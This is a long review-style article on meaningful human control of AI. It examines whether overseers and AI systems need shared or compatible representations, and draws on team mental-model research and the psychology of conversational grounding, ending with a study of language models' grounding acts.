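# Shared and mutually compatible representations between human overseers and AI systems

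## The requirement and why human control is thought to need it

A human overseer supervises an AI system in use and can correct, stop or overrule it. Examples are a driver watching over a car that steers itself and a recruiter working from an algorithm's ranking. The overseer and the system each act on representations of the task, the surroundings and each other. A representation is any internal state that a person or system uses to predict events and choose actions. It need not be conscious, so a lane-keeping program's estimate of where the road ends counts as one. A mental model is a person's representation of how something works, which the person uses to describe, explain and predict it. One theory of human control over AI holds that the overseer's and the system's representations must be compatible before anyone can properly control the system and answer for what it does.

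That theory concerns meaningful human control, which keeps a system responsive to human reasons and makes it fair to hold people responsible for the system's behaviour. The phrase comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) gave it a philosophical basis in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of moral responsibility, on which people are responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own, and turned its two parts into conditions on machines. Under the tracking condition, the system's behaviour must vary with the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and with the relevant facts. Under the tracing condition, at least one person who designs or uses the system must be in a position to understand its capabilities and possible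 effects, and that others may legitimately hold that person to account for those effects. Both conditions are necessary, but meeting them does not make the conduct good. For example, a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack may have it under meaningful control.

Neither condition tells an engineer what to build. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023), at Delft University of Technology, therefore derived four properties that a designer can work on:

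1. The system has an explicit "moral operational design domain", a description of the situations in which it can and ought to operate, and the AI stays inside it.
2. Humans and AI agents have appropriate and mutually compatible representations.
3. The relevant people have the ability and authority to control the system, so that they can act on their responsibility.
4. Explicit links connect what the AI does to the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

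The group, a mix of engineers, computer scientists, philosophers, ethnographers and designers, took the two conditions as given, brainstormed ways to bring them about, and sorted the ideas into themes. They consider all four properties necessary but not jointly sufficient, and each a matter of degree. Because they did not deduce the properties from the conditions, a separate argument is needed to establish whether control requires the second property.

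### What the second property demands

The full requirement is that human and AI agents must have "appropriate and mutually compatible representations of the human-AI system and its context". These representations include the tasks, who does each one, the desired outcomes, the environment, and each party's abilities and limits. The AI must allow for people's physical and mental limits, and people must allow for the AI's weaknesses, or they will over-rely on it and accept output they should have rejected. The representations must also include the human reasons set out in the moral operational design domain. For an automated car, these might be safety, shorter journeys and the independence of older passengers. Such reasons change with time and setting, so both parties must be able to update their representations.

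"Compatible" means, roughly, that the two sets of expectations do not lead to conflicting actions, as they would if a driver and a car each treated the other as in charge. For each system, designers decide what each party needs to represent and in how much detail. For example, a car approaching a pedestrian may need to represent only that person's position and path, or also their height, age and probable intention. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues offer no general rule for deciding this, but they recommend coactive design, a method for working out what people and machines must be able to observe and predict about each other.

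Their constructed hiring scenario shows how much can depend on a single word. Applicants record video answers to questions the employer set in advance. An algorithm scores each recording by relating facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice to traits such as creativity and conscientiousness. It was trained on interviews with the employer's current staff and their annual performance reviews. The employer chooses a pass mark, and the software compiles the list for the next round. Applicants never see their scores, and neither they nor the employer gets an explanation of them. The employer hopes to save on screening staff and hire a more diverse workforce.

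The employer, the applicant and the algorithm each represent "competence" differently. To the employer it presumably means doing this job well, including teamwork and creativity, whose meanings vary between workplaces. An applicant may take it to mean the experience she describes in her answers, and prepare accordingly. The algorithm uses a statistical relation between how current employees look and sound on video and how their managers rated them. Suppose the employer now raises the pass mark to get more competent recruits. The new list contains the people who most resemble well-reviewed staff. If past reviewers favoured a certain manner of speaking, the change works against the diversity the employer also wanted. The software has not malfunctioned, and the employer had full authority over the pass mark. Tracking still fails, because the scores would not change if the employer decided that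 teamwork mattered more than self-assurance. Applicants are even worse off, since they never see how the algorithm judged their competence and so cannot dispute it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues suggest explaining scores in terms that connect what an applicant did to what competence means in that particular job, which could at least expose the mismatch.

### The argument, step by step

The Delft authors warn that incompatible representations can leave a system unresponsive to human reasons. They do not lay the reasoning out as premises, but one can reconstruct it:

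1. A system is under meaningful human control only if its behaviour responds to the relevant human reasons.
2. A system can respond only to what it represents.
3. A person can correct only what he or she can predict or diagnose.
4. So person and system both need representations, and the two must fit.

The first premise, the tracking condition, is stricter than it looks. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow the idea of tracking from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which tracking depends on what would happen if things were different. Their example is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without a mistake because most of the wolves in its photographs stood in snow. It would have labelled a husky in snow a wolf. A good record on past cases, such as a hiring tool's record of picking good people, is therefore weak evidence of tracking.

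With such a broad definition of representation, the second premise is close to a truism. If no state inside the system would differ when a reason differs, its behaviour cannot differ either. The important question is how good the representation has to be. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), on technologies for crisis management such as robot swarms working with people, divides tracking into two requirements. The system must represent relevant facts "accurately enough for the task", and it must respond to the values, purposes and changing instructions of the people responsible. It can do both by proxy. A speed limiter with a map of school zones serves a concern for children without representing any children. Planners can also remove the system's need to represent something by accounting for it themselves when they design the system's surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue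 that a car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still be under meaningful control if separate lanes ensure that it never meets one.

For the third premise, *What does "Meaningful Human Control" mean?*, a guide to the ethics of military AI, draws on the ethicist Deane Baker's view that to control something, one must know how to do so. An operator who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is in the loop and affects the outcome, but has no meaningful control. Taken literally, the premise is too strong, because anyone can stop a machine when they see it doing harm, even if they don't know the cause. But whoever presses the stop button is predicting that the machine will halt and that halting is safer than carrying on, and at motorway speed the second prediction may be wrong.

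The conclusion still does not follow, because premises 2 and 3 give each party an adequate representation of its own, and two adequate representations might not fit together. The missing premise is about how corrections work. A person corrects a system through a signal, such as a pass mark, a written instruction or a turn of the wheel, and the system acts on that signal according to its own representation. If the system uses the signal differently from how the person expects, the correction fails, as it did with the raised pass mark. With this premise added, the conclusion follows, but the representations need to fit only where one party relies on the other, which is a much smaller area than everything the two of them represent.

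A driving-simulator experiment offers some evidence that people notice this kind of fit. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, had 24 drivers overtake slower traffic in a car that kept its own speed and followed a pre-recorded steering path. On every automated run, the path led towards a motorcycle without warning, and only the driver's steering could prevent a crash. The researchers turned the second property into three statements for drivers to rate from 1 to 10, which were that the car understood their intentions, that they understood its behaviour, and that the two were working towards the same goal. Drivers felt less understood when their steering forces conflicted more with the automation's. In their comments, they linked mismatched intentions and resistance at the wheel to a weaker sense of control, and said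 that gentle guidance in line with their intentions helped. The participants were 23 to 36 years old and came from the student and research community at Delft, and George and colleagues treat the results as preliminary evidence for their method. Another limitation is that the ratings measure felt control, and a driver could feel understood even by a car that is about to crash.

### Control without much in common

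People control many things with which they share very few representations. *What does “Meaningful Human Control” mean?* quotes Daniel Dennett's definition, under which A controls B if A can drive B into whichever of B's normal states A wants. This definition doesn't require shared representations, and a kettle meets it. The kettle's owner alone has to know its states and how to bring them about, which works because the states are few and the kettle makes no choices for its owner. But people use AI systems to make choices for them, often in circumstances the overseer never sees. The system must therefore contain, in some form, what the overseer wants, and the more discretion it has, the more of what the overseer wants it must contain.

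People in an institution share a great deal of understanding, most of it unspoken, even where control seems not to need it, as when a minister controls a ministry without having read most of its files. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that delegation between people works through shared understanding that the person in charge can check. Professional training and unwritten organisational knowledge convey the purposes of the work, and a manager can ask a subordinate whether he sees why something matters. In their view, an AI agent offers none of these channels reliably, so people must write the purposes down before it starts. This may underestimate current language models, which have absorbed a lot of written professional culture and can answer the manager's question at length. But their argument depends only on the fact that a good answer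 still doesn't guarantee what the agent will do next.

The best version of the objection comes from animals. A shepherd can control a sheepdog even though the dog has no notion of ownership or the price of wool, and the shepherd has little idea of what the dog can smell. An essay published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute rejects comparisons between dogs and machines because a dog has dispositions that precede human intervention, whereas engineers make a machine's behaviour. This difference matters for responsibility, because if a machine fails to represent something important, somebody either chose that design or overlooked the gap. But it doesn't explain the shepherd's success, which comes from training. Training has made a handful of whistles and movements predictable to both sides, so their expectations agree about those signals while almost everything else in their heads differs.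 The example shows that control doesn't need similar representations, though it may still need compatible ones.

### Whose understanding counts

The second objection comes from the theory itself. Tracing requires at least one person to have the relevant understanding, and that person may be a designer. Tracking may also concern the reasons of designers or legislators instead of the operator's. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), which adapts the theory to scientific research, interprets it to mean that when many people build and use a system, the conditions need to hold for only some of them. An engineer at the manufacturer could then have all the understanding while the overseer had none, and a requirement on the overseer's mental model would seem unnecessary.

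Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which nobody satisfies the tracing condition. The programmers of a weapon know its weaknesses well but do not feel responsible for its use, which they regard as the commanders' business. The commanders accept that responsibility and overestimate the weapon because they lack training. Between them they have all the necessary understanding, but no single person has both the technical knowledge and the awareness of responsibility. A designer can satisfy the condition only if she also knows that she will be answerable for how the system behaves in use.

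In their discussion of aircraft that avoid collisions automatically, the two philosophers give the pilot a duty to check beforehand whether the system will let him do what he ought to do, and give designers a duty to make that check feasible. If the designers fail, responsibility for an accident may pass back to them. But they are not in the cockpit to intervene, so an arrangement that relies on the pilot loses control when he cannot act, whoever is responsible afterwards. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) applies this to software, warning that an organisation that gives responsibility to one role and operational control to another preserves the gap between them by design. It cites interviews about tracking and tracing with 103 users of Tesla's driver-assistance features, and proposes similar interviews about agents that prepare changes to live software. One question asks when people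 believe human approval is required, which is a direct and easy way to check an overseer's mental model.

Recent definitions differ on this point. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, define meaningful human control as the combination of human understanding, intervention and traceable responsibility, and they require people to understand how the system makes decisions. This settles the objection by definition, and they acknowledge that no definition is universally accepted. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, by contrast, distributes control among drivers, designers, regulators and society at large, and finds it striking that one framework for autonomous weapons considers only the operator. The people nearest the machine have proximal reasons, such as wanting to brake now, while those further away supply distal reasons,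 which are the values and norms behind the activity.

Baum and colleagues use this distinction to work out what an overseer must understand when there are too many actions to watch. Their example is a research-group leader whose AI agent handles dozens of messages an hour. Over a week, the agent declines a number of meetings, each for a sound reason, such as a taken slot or a marginal topic. The refusals fall disproportionately on students seeking supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The agent has responded to every proximal reason but missed the leader's commitment to mentoring, and she could not have seen the problem from any single refusal. Baum and colleagues propose that she write a "normative agenda" in advance, setting out purposes, limits, what should count in open cases, and when the agent should hand a matter back to her. She then inspects what the agent did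 and revises the agenda. The agent must adapt its behaviour to each revision before her next inspection. She must also be able to check its record against the agenda, which she could not do if the record consisted of a million justifications. These requirements put the Delft group's demands for mutual representation and updating in a form that a builder could test. Baum and colleagues leave open whether present systems can meet them, and hold that high-risk deployments should wait until they can.

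The argument supports a narrower reading of the second property than the phrase "shared representations" suggests. A system must represent, directly or by proxy, the facts and reasons on which its choices depend. Anyone expected to correct it must be able to foresee the effects of a correction well enough for that task, and the person and the system must not hold conflicting expectations where one relies on the other. At least one person in the chain must have technical understanding and know that they will be held responsible for the results. The argument gives no reason to think that an overseer must know how the system computes its output, or that the overseer and the system must categorize the world in the same way. An overseer who is not expected to intervene may need to know very little. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues leave the question of how much of the property is sufficient in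 a given context to close study of that context.

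## Shared, accurate and compatible models in teams

Psychologists have studied how well teammates' expectations fit together since about 1990, mostly under the name of shared mental models. A shared mental model is knowledge of the task and the team that is similar enough across members for them to anticipate one another. "Shared" can refer to four relations. Two people's models are similar if they have much the same content, accurate if they match the facts, and compatible if they lead to expectations and actions that do not conflict. Knowledge can also be distributed, meaning that members know different things and everyone knows whom to ask. A team may have one of these without the others, and evidence that one is valuable does little to show that the others are.

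### Comparing models by their answers

Jonker, van Riemsdijk and Vermeulen (2011), in *Shared mental models*, wanted a definition that covered both people and software agents, so they compared models by their answers to a set of questions about the task and the team. The models are shared to the extent that the answers are equivalent. This allows a driver's mental model to be compared with a car's software, although the two have no parts in common. If the driver and the car give equivalent answers to 15 questions out of 20, their models are three-quarters shared for those 20 questions. Andrews and colleagues (2022) point out in *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams*, a review of the field, that the answers can be whole sentences, provided there is a sound way to tell whether two of them are equivalent.

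How far two models are shared therefore depends on the questions used to compare them. The driver's and the car's models might match on every question about the route but on none about what happens if a lorry cuts in. Jonker and colleagues leave accuracy out of the definition because judging it means comparing a model with the facts or an expert's model, not a teammate's.

The simplest case has one question, "Who is in control of the steering?", and two possible answers, which give four combinations:

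| | The car's software treats the car as in control | The car's software treats the driver as in control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The driver believes the car is in control | They agree, and the car steers. | They disagree, and nobody steers. |
| The driver believes the driver is in control | They disagree, and both steer, possibly against each other. | They agree, and the driver steers. |

The two disagreements take different amounts of time to notice. When both parties steer, the driver can feel the wheel resisting, as the drivers in the Delft simulator study did. When nobody steers on a straight road, nothing happens at first, and the driver may notice only when the car leaves its lane.

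Similarity is only a sign of compatibility, and a badly worded question can make matching answers indicate the opposite. Suppose a researcher asks each party "Are you in control?" In the two safe cells, one party answers yes and the other no. In the two dangerous cells, both answer yes or both answer no, so a count of matching answers would score these cells as perfectly shared. The researcher can avoid this by naming the roles in the question.

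Two parties can also agree and both be wrong. Suppose a driver and her car's navigation system rely on the same outdated map, which includes a bridge that the council demolished last year. They would give the same answers to every question about the route, and the system's directions don't surprise her, but the route leads to the missing bridge. Their agreement removes a safeguard, because if the driver had known the bridge was gone, the car's choice of road would have surprised her and she would have corrected it. This danger does not arise for some questions, where any answer works as long as everyone shares it. Andrews and colleagues give the example of people passing on the right in a hallway. But a whole crew can be mistaken about the flight characteristics of an aircraft.

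Models can also be very different and still be compatible. Suppose a car and its driver are approaching a cyclist. The car represents an object at a certain distance, with a speed and a likely path. The driver sees a schoolchild with a heavy bag who might wobble. Their descriptions of what is ahead and their reasons for slowing down would be very different, but both would predict that in the next few seconds the car will slow down and leave plenty of room. For most purposes, then, models are compatible if they agree on the questions where one party relies on the other. Even there the answers can differ harmlessly, as when the driver expects a gap of a metre and a half and the car leaves two. But this compatibility can be fragile. If the child rides up onto the pavement, the car may speed up while the driver still expects the child to swerve back. Parties whose underlying models are similar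 and accurate are more likely to stay compatible when the situation changes.

The fourth relation, distribution, is studied as transactive memory, a term from the psychologist Daniel Wegner. A group has a transactive memory when its members hold different knowledge and also know who knows what. For example, a car monitors its tyre pressures and its driver knows that the passenger gets carsick. Neither needs the other's information as long as each can get it when it matters, but they do need to share an accurate directory of who knows what. A driver who wrongly thinks that the car monitors the road for ice will not watch for it herself.

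Nancy Cooke, a psychologist who studies teams, has proposed measures that suit such specialised groups. One tests members only on knowledge of their own role, another tests them on their teammates' roles, and a third checks whether at least one person knows each important fact. According to Andrews and colleagues, Cooke found that members of teams ranging from avionics troubleshooters to undergraduates often became less specialised over time and learned more about each other's roles, and that this was associated with better performance.

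### Taskwork and teamwork

The original theory relied mainly on similarity. Janis Cannon-Bowers, Eduardo Salas and Sharolyn Converse developed it around 1990 to guide team training, after observing that expert teams could often coordinate without speaking. They proposed that members could predict what the others would need and do because they all understood the situation in much the same way. Such predictions should be most useful when there is no time to talk.

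They proposed that each member has up to four models. The equipment model covers the machinery and how it works, which for a driver might include what the lane-keeping system does. The task model covers procedures, likely problems and the surroundings, such as the route and the traffic. The team interaction model covers roles, responsibilities and who tells what to whom, such as the signal for taking over the wheel. The team model covers the other members' skills, habits and weaknesses, such as the fact that the car's camera works poorly in low sun. Later researchers usually combined the first two as taskwork and the last two as teamwork. Knowing who is steering is part of teamwork, so a driver can know the road and the machinery perfectly and still end up in one of the dangerous cells.

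### Evidence from human teams

In an early laboratory test, *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance* (Mathieu, Goodwin and Heffner, 2000), 56 pairs of undergraduates flew a series of missions in a flight-combat game on a personal computer. Each student separately rated how closely various concepts were related, and an algorithm turned the ratings into networks and measured how similar the partners' networks were. Pairs with more similar models, whether of taskwork or teamwork, went on to work together better and to perform better. Team process, which here included coordination, cooperation and communication, accounted for the whole effect of similarity on performance.

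This experiment could not show whether the accuracy of similar models also matters. *Team mental models and team performance* (Lim and Klein, 2006) summarises the mixed results of studies that measured accuracy as well. An experiment by Marks and colleagues found that teams with more accurate models did better, but Webber and colleagues found no significant relation. In a second laboratory study, from 2005, Mathieu's group judged the quality of students' models by comparing them with those of several experts. Quality alone did not predict how well teams did, but teams did best when their teamwork models were both similar and good.

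Lim and Klein then studied the question in 71 combat teams in the Singapore army. The army had randomly assigned seven or eight conscripts to each team. Ten weeks later, each soldier was given 14 statements about equipment and procedures and rated how closely related the statements in each of the 91 pairs were. Each soldier then did the same for 14 statements about how teams work together. A program called Pathfinder turned each set of ratings into a network. Lim and Klein measured the similarity of two soldiers' models as the proportion of links their networks shared, and accuracy as the overlap with the averaged model of three army captains. Three weeks after the ratings, trained assessors rated the teams on a jungle circuit with tasks such as laying an ambush and evacuating casualties.

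Similarity and accuracy both predicted the performance ratings. For taskwork models, performance correlated at 0.29 with similarity and 0.42 with accuracy; for teamwork models, the correlations were 0.21 and 0.23. After allowing for differences between the three battalions, taskwork similarity and accuracy together explained a further 19 per cent of the variation in performance. The teamwork measures, analysed separately, explained a further 10 per cent, although the individual contribution of teamwork similarity fell just short of the usual threshold for significance. The soldiers' models were measured before the assessment, so good performance in it cannot have produced them, although earlier successes might have.

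Lim and Klein also expected similarity to help more in teams with accurate models, but found no sign of this. Their result does not establish that agreeing on something false is harmless. Average similarity was only 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.04, so hardly any team can have agreed closely on a wrong model, as the driver and car with the same bad map do. Interactions of this kind are also hard to detect with 71 teams. The standard of accuracy was also a matter of opinion, since the three captains' teamwork models overlapped by only 0.59 on average.

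The largest synthesis for this period is DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010), in *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork*, which combines 65 studies of 3,738 groups. It sorts the studies by what they measured, and the table gives average correlations after a correction for unreliable measurement:

| What the studies measured | Correlation with team process | Correlation with performance |
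| --- | --- | --- |
| Similarity of models | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Accuracy of models | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Transactive memory, all measures | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| Transactive memory, specialisation only | 0.55 | 0.35 |

A correlation of 0.30 means that similarity accounts for about 9 per cent of the variation in performance. The effect is real, but many teams that think alike could still do badly. Transactive memory's apparent advantage depends on how researchers measured it. Many used broad questionnaires that also asked how smoothly the team coordinated and how far members relied on each other's knowledge, and a team that coordinates smoothly will score well on process. In the studies that measured only whether members had specialised knowledge and understood who specialised in what, the correlation with performance falls to 0.35, about the same as for accuracy. Only four of the 65 studies looked at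 both mental models and transactive memory, so direct comparisons are rare.

In theory, teams with no time to talk should benefit most from having similar and accurate models, so DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus expected the strongest effects in "action teams" such as combat units and surgical crews. The correlation with team process was indeed higher in action teams (0.33) than in teams that make decisions together (0.15). Contrary to the theory, however, the correlation with performance was lowest in action teams, at 0.25, compared with 0.40 in decision-making teams and 0.52 in project teams. A driver who has to seize the wheel is in a situation much more like an action team's than a project team's, so the evidence for a link with performance is weakest for the kind of oversight where mismatched expectations seem most dangerous.

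*Measuring Shared Team Mental Models* (2010), which covers 23 studies, found that teams whose members had more similar mental models tended to perform better, however researchers measured similarity. The link between similarity and team process, meaning how members work together, depended on the method. When members rated statements on a scale, the average correlation with process was −0.05. When researchers used Pathfinder, which captures how members connect ideas, it was 0.31, though this figure comes from only three studies with 116 groups. Two people can agree with the same statements about a job but organise the ideas differently, and how they organise them seems to matter more for working together.

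All these figures are averages over whatever the researchers chose to ask about, but some parts of a model surely matter more than others. Jonker, van Riemsdijk and colleagues argue this in *Compositionality of Team Mental Models in Relation to Sharedness and Team Performance*, and add that the important parts change with circumstances. *Shared mental models and task decomposition* (2022) argues that members who see a task as divisible into separate pieces do not all need similar models, and that needless overlap may overload them with information and worsen the team's performance. This matters to an overseer because every additional fact about how a system works takes attention from the few she needs in order to correct it.

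### Matching knowledge or interaction

Cooke and her colleagues question the assumption, behind most of these studies, that testing members separately and combining their scores measures a team's thinking. Their view, known as interactive team cognition, is that a team's thinking takes place largely in the exchanges between its members. A crew whose members would all pass the same test may still fail if the one who sees the warning light says nothing. Cooke therefore recommends studying the team as a whole, for example by having members fill in a questionnaire together, so that leadership, personality and communication habits affect the answers as they affect the work. Andrews and colleagues found in 2022 that very few researchers had done so.

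The flight-combat experiment fits this view, since similar models helped only through the way the pairs worked together. The steering example fits it too. The table describes beliefs at one moment, but a driver and car get out of a dangerous cell through an exchange, such as a chime and a hand on the wheel. A pair with a dependable handover signal may be safer than one whose beliefs usually match but that has no way to notice when they stop matching. Linguists call this kind of checking and repair "grounding".

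Defenders of shared knowledge can reply that interaction does not fully explain team performance. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus tested this statistically, though not as an answer to Cooke. Team process and cohesion (how attached members are to the team) together explained 11.6 per cent of the variation in performance. Adding measures of what members knew, and how that knowledge was spread among them, raised this to 18.4 per cent. If knowledge mattered only through interaction, and the studies had measured interaction well, adding these measures should not have raised the figure. But the knowledge measures included those broad transactive memory questionnaires, which included questions about coordination, so some of the extra 6.8 points may reflect interaction.

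Lim and Klein found that similarity predicted soldiers' performance, and they suggest that the link was direct because soldiers under fire have little time to discuss anything. However, they did not measure team process, so they could not test whether similarity affected performance through it, and their result does not provide a second reply.

The dispute is partly about timing, because team members need some shared understanding to interpret a short message, and they need messages to keep that understanding up to date. Cooke's view implies that testing the overseer on the system's manual and separately testing the system on a benchmark cannot establish that the two will work together.

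### What carries over to teams with an AI

Whether any of this applies to AI systems depends partly on whether a machine can be a teammate. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman thinks designers should drop the idea because it encourages people to expect too much, and should instead talk of "supertools" or "active appliances" that leave the human in control. The US National Academies' report *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) acknowledges that current systems fall well short of good teammates, but keeps the term because it defines a team as members who depend on one another for a common goal, and they need not be human or have equal authority. A soldier's helmet and map do not qualify, because they have no independent part in the work. The report's example is the search for survivors after an apartment building collapsed in Surfside, Florida, in 2021, where rescuers worked with dogs and drones that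 did not need to search as a person would.

Like the shepherd and the sheepdog, that example supports compatibility much more than similarity. However, the committee judges that a human-AI team will outperform a person or an AI working alone only if the people can predict what the system will do, trust it to the right degree, make accurate decisions from its output and control it in time.

People also acquire their models differently from machines. Human teammates arrive with a lifetime of experience and adjust to each other as they work. Andrews and colleagues describe four influences on each party's model: prior knowledge, the task environment, the teammate and the system's designer. The designer influences a person's model mainly through training and instructions, but may determine an AI's whole model before the work begins. Some systems never revise that model, so the human has to do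 all the adjusting, and a mismatch that two people would resolve quickly may last as long as the system is in use.

Much of the early research on human-AI teams did not measure whether models were shared. A review by Andrews and colleagues describes a robotics group that gave several robots a common store of knowledge, including a representation of their human partner, and reported in 2020 that this helped in a virtual task. But the group never examined the human's own model, so it showed only that the robots shared a model with each other. Another project asked people how well they and a virtual agent understood each other, and found that higher ratings went with more trust and better performance. People might also give high ratings when their understanding is wrong, however. The review concluded that no version of the shared-model idea yet had a measured link to better performance in human-AI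 teams.

Two years later, Schmutz, Outland and colleagues (2024) came to the same conclusion in *AI-teaming*. One experiment they reviewed compared four kinds of team in a simulated emergency: people only, two people with an AI, one person with two AIs, and AIs only. The mixed teams performed worst, and the people in them had weaker shared models than people in all-human teams. In studies of three-member crews operating an unmanned aircraft, members of crews that included an AI volunteered less information to one another and asked for less. These experiments predate the language-model agents of 2026, which can at least discuss a plan in ordinary language, so the findings about communication may be the first to go out of date.

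Some of the difficulty may come from people's expectations of AI. In an interview study that Schmutz and colleagues describe, researchers told participants that a human teammate was an AI. The participants said that having an AI in the team made it harder to develop a common understanding. Better software alone would not have helped these teams, because they had no AI.

*Shared Mental Models in Human-Agent Team Decision Making* (Walsh, 2023), a Georgia Tech dissertation that neither review takes into account, reports a more encouraging result. Walsh built shared models into decision support systems and varied how correct the task model was and how complete the team models were. Shared models made decisions faster and more accurate. Performance improved when the person and the AI each had a model of the other, but the effects were mixed when only one did and that one had to do the adapting.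 This is some support for the Delft group's demand that representations be mutual, although it is one project, and it tests a way of designing systems more than it tests whether people and machines with matching models generally do better.

Nearly all of this research, on both human and mixed teams, measures performance as its outcome, but a team can perform well without anyone being able to control it. In the emergency simulation, the teams with no humans performed best. The National Academies report cites a NATO working group's view that a person has meaningful control only if they are free to choose, can affect what the system does, have time to do so, understand the situation well enough, and can predict how the system will behave. An experiment on shared models could test the ability to predict directly by asking people what a correction will do before they make it, then checking whether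 they were right.

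## Common ground and how it is built and repaired

Common ground is what two parties both know or assume, and know that they share. This mutual knowledge distinguishes it from the shared mental models that team psychologists measure, which can match without either party knowing it. Suppose a driver believes her car is in control of the steering, and the car's software has registered the same, but she can't tell that it has. She may grip the wheel to be safe, and then both are steering. Grounding is the signalling, checking and repair by which the parties establish that one has understood the other.

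### The regress of mutual knowledge

It is hard to say how much each party must know about the other's knowledge for a reference to succeed. *Definite reference and mutual knowledge* (Clark and Marshall, 1981) illustrates the problem with a cinema that shows a different Marx Brothers film every night. Ann asks Bob, "Have you ever seen the movie showing at the Roxy tonight?" She means *Monkey Business*, so she has to know that it is the film showing. But suppose they both read an early newspaper that wrongly listed *A Day at the Races*, and only Ann has seen the correction in the late edition. Bob will think of the wrong film, so Ann must also know that Bob knows *Monkey Business* is showing.

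Now suppose Bob has seen the correction too. Ann can tell, because he circled it in red, but he doesn't know that she has seen it. He will probably assume she is still relying on the early edition, and will again take her to mean *A Day at the Races*. So Ann must know that Bob knows that she knows. Clark and Marshall used further cases, with a pencil mark and a mirror, to show that a similar failure is possible however many levels one adds.

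The philosopher Stephen Schiffer had therefore defined mutual knowledge of a fact as an endless series:

1. A knows it, and B knows it.
2. A knows that B knows it, and B knows that A knows it.
3. A knows that B knows that A knows it, and the same with A and B exchanged.
4. And so on without end.

If each level takes even a moment to check, Ann will never finish, yet people refer to films, dogs and asparagus in a few seconds. Gilbert Harman compressed the series into one statement that refers to itself (A and B know the fact, and know this whole statement), but Ann would still have to check everything the statement implies.

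Clark and Marshall proposed that people look for a situation that justifies assuming all the levels at once, instead of checking them one by one. To do this, people use rules of thumb called copresence heuristics. Ann and Bob have physical copresence if they are standing in front of the cinema's poster and can see each other looking at it. They have linguistic copresence if one of them has just mentioned the film to the other. Membership of the same community also counts, so two people who know they are both from Toronto can assume that both know its landmarks. Indirect copresence covers what follows easily from something already shared. For example, once someone has mentioned a car, it is safe to talk about "the steering wheel". These heuristics can mislead, but they take very little time. Some philosophers still defend the endless series of levels. *The simplicity of mutual knowledge* (2010),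 for example, argues against the objection that no mind could hold it.

Most of these heuristics are weaker between a person and an AI agent. A document open on the overseer's screen counts as copresent only if the agent has loaded it and she can see that it has. Community membership is also unreliable, because a language model is trained on text from thousands of communities and she can't tell which one's habits it will follow. Linguistic copresence works best, but only while the earlier messages remain in the text the model processes.

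### How an instruction becomes common ground

Suppose a clinic manager tells an AI agent, "Clear the old bookings from Friday's list." The agent asks whether "old" means bookings made before this month or those that patients have cancelled. She replies, "Cancelled." The agent writes that it will remove the four cancelled bookings and keep the other eleven, and she tells it to go ahead.

*Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) divides a contribution to a conversation into a presentation phase and an acceptance phase. The manager's first message is only a presentation. It becomes a contribution once the listener gives evidence of having understood and the speaker accepts that evidence. A listener can fail to notice a message, notice it without hearing it properly, hear it without understanding it, or understand it. The agent had received every word but could not tell what "old"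 meant. Its question started a smaller contribution inside the acceptance phase, with its own presentation and acceptance.

Clark and Brennan argue that people look for positive evidence of understanding and don't settle for the absence of complaints. The evidence may be an acknowledgement such as "uh huh", a relevant next turn, or continued attention. "Understood" from the agent would have been an acknowledgement. The count of four and eleven was much better evidence, because if the agent had misunderstood, the manager might well have noticed that the numbers were wrong. Every piece of evidence is itself a message that someone could misunderstand, which threatens a second regress. A relevant next turn stops this regress because it accepts the last contribution while starting the next one.

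People need enough evidence of understanding to meet what Clark and Brennan call the grounding criterion, which is that both parties believe the listener has understood well enough for current purposes. In *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, Brennan gives the example of a man arranging to meet a friend at a restaurant. If he'll be sitting at the bar anyway, he needs less evidence that his friend has the time right. Similarly, the clinic manager could accept just "done" if the booking system keeps deleted entries for a month, but she should want the four names if deletion is permanent.

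The manager's vague first message may have been a sensible way to save effort. Clark and Brennan hold that people minimise their joint effort, from the start of a contribution to its acceptance, and don't try to make each message perfect. *Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986) describes how speakers and listeners repair, expand or replace a description until they reach one that both accept. Writing a full definition of "old" would have taken the manager longer than answering one question with one word. But if the agent never asks, she must either specify everything in advance or inspect everything afterwards. The effort is also unequal, because an agent can write a thousand words with almost no effort, and she has to read them.

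The medium also affects how much effort grounding takes. Clark and Brennan distinguish media by whether the parties share a place, can see and hear each other, receive messages immediately, can send them simultaneously, take turns in a fixed order, can reread messages, and can revise them before sending. Each missing feature makes some part of the work harder, such as composing a message, pointing something out or repairing a mistake. Text chat makes it easy to reread and revise messages, but the recipient can't nod or frown while a sentence is being typed, so a misunderstanding may run for several turns before anyone notices it. When an agent works for an hour between messages, a late repair also means redoing all the work it built on the mistake.

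### What language models do

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, measured how often language models clarify, follow up and acknowledge. They took 100 conversations from each of three collections, in which one person gave emotional support, taught English or asked for a donation. At each of that person's turns, they had a model write the next message from the conversation so far. GPT-3.5's messages were on average 77.5 per cent less likely than the human messages to contain one of these grounding acts. In the emotional-support conversations, people asked for clarification in 3 per cent of their messages, and GPT-3.5 never did.

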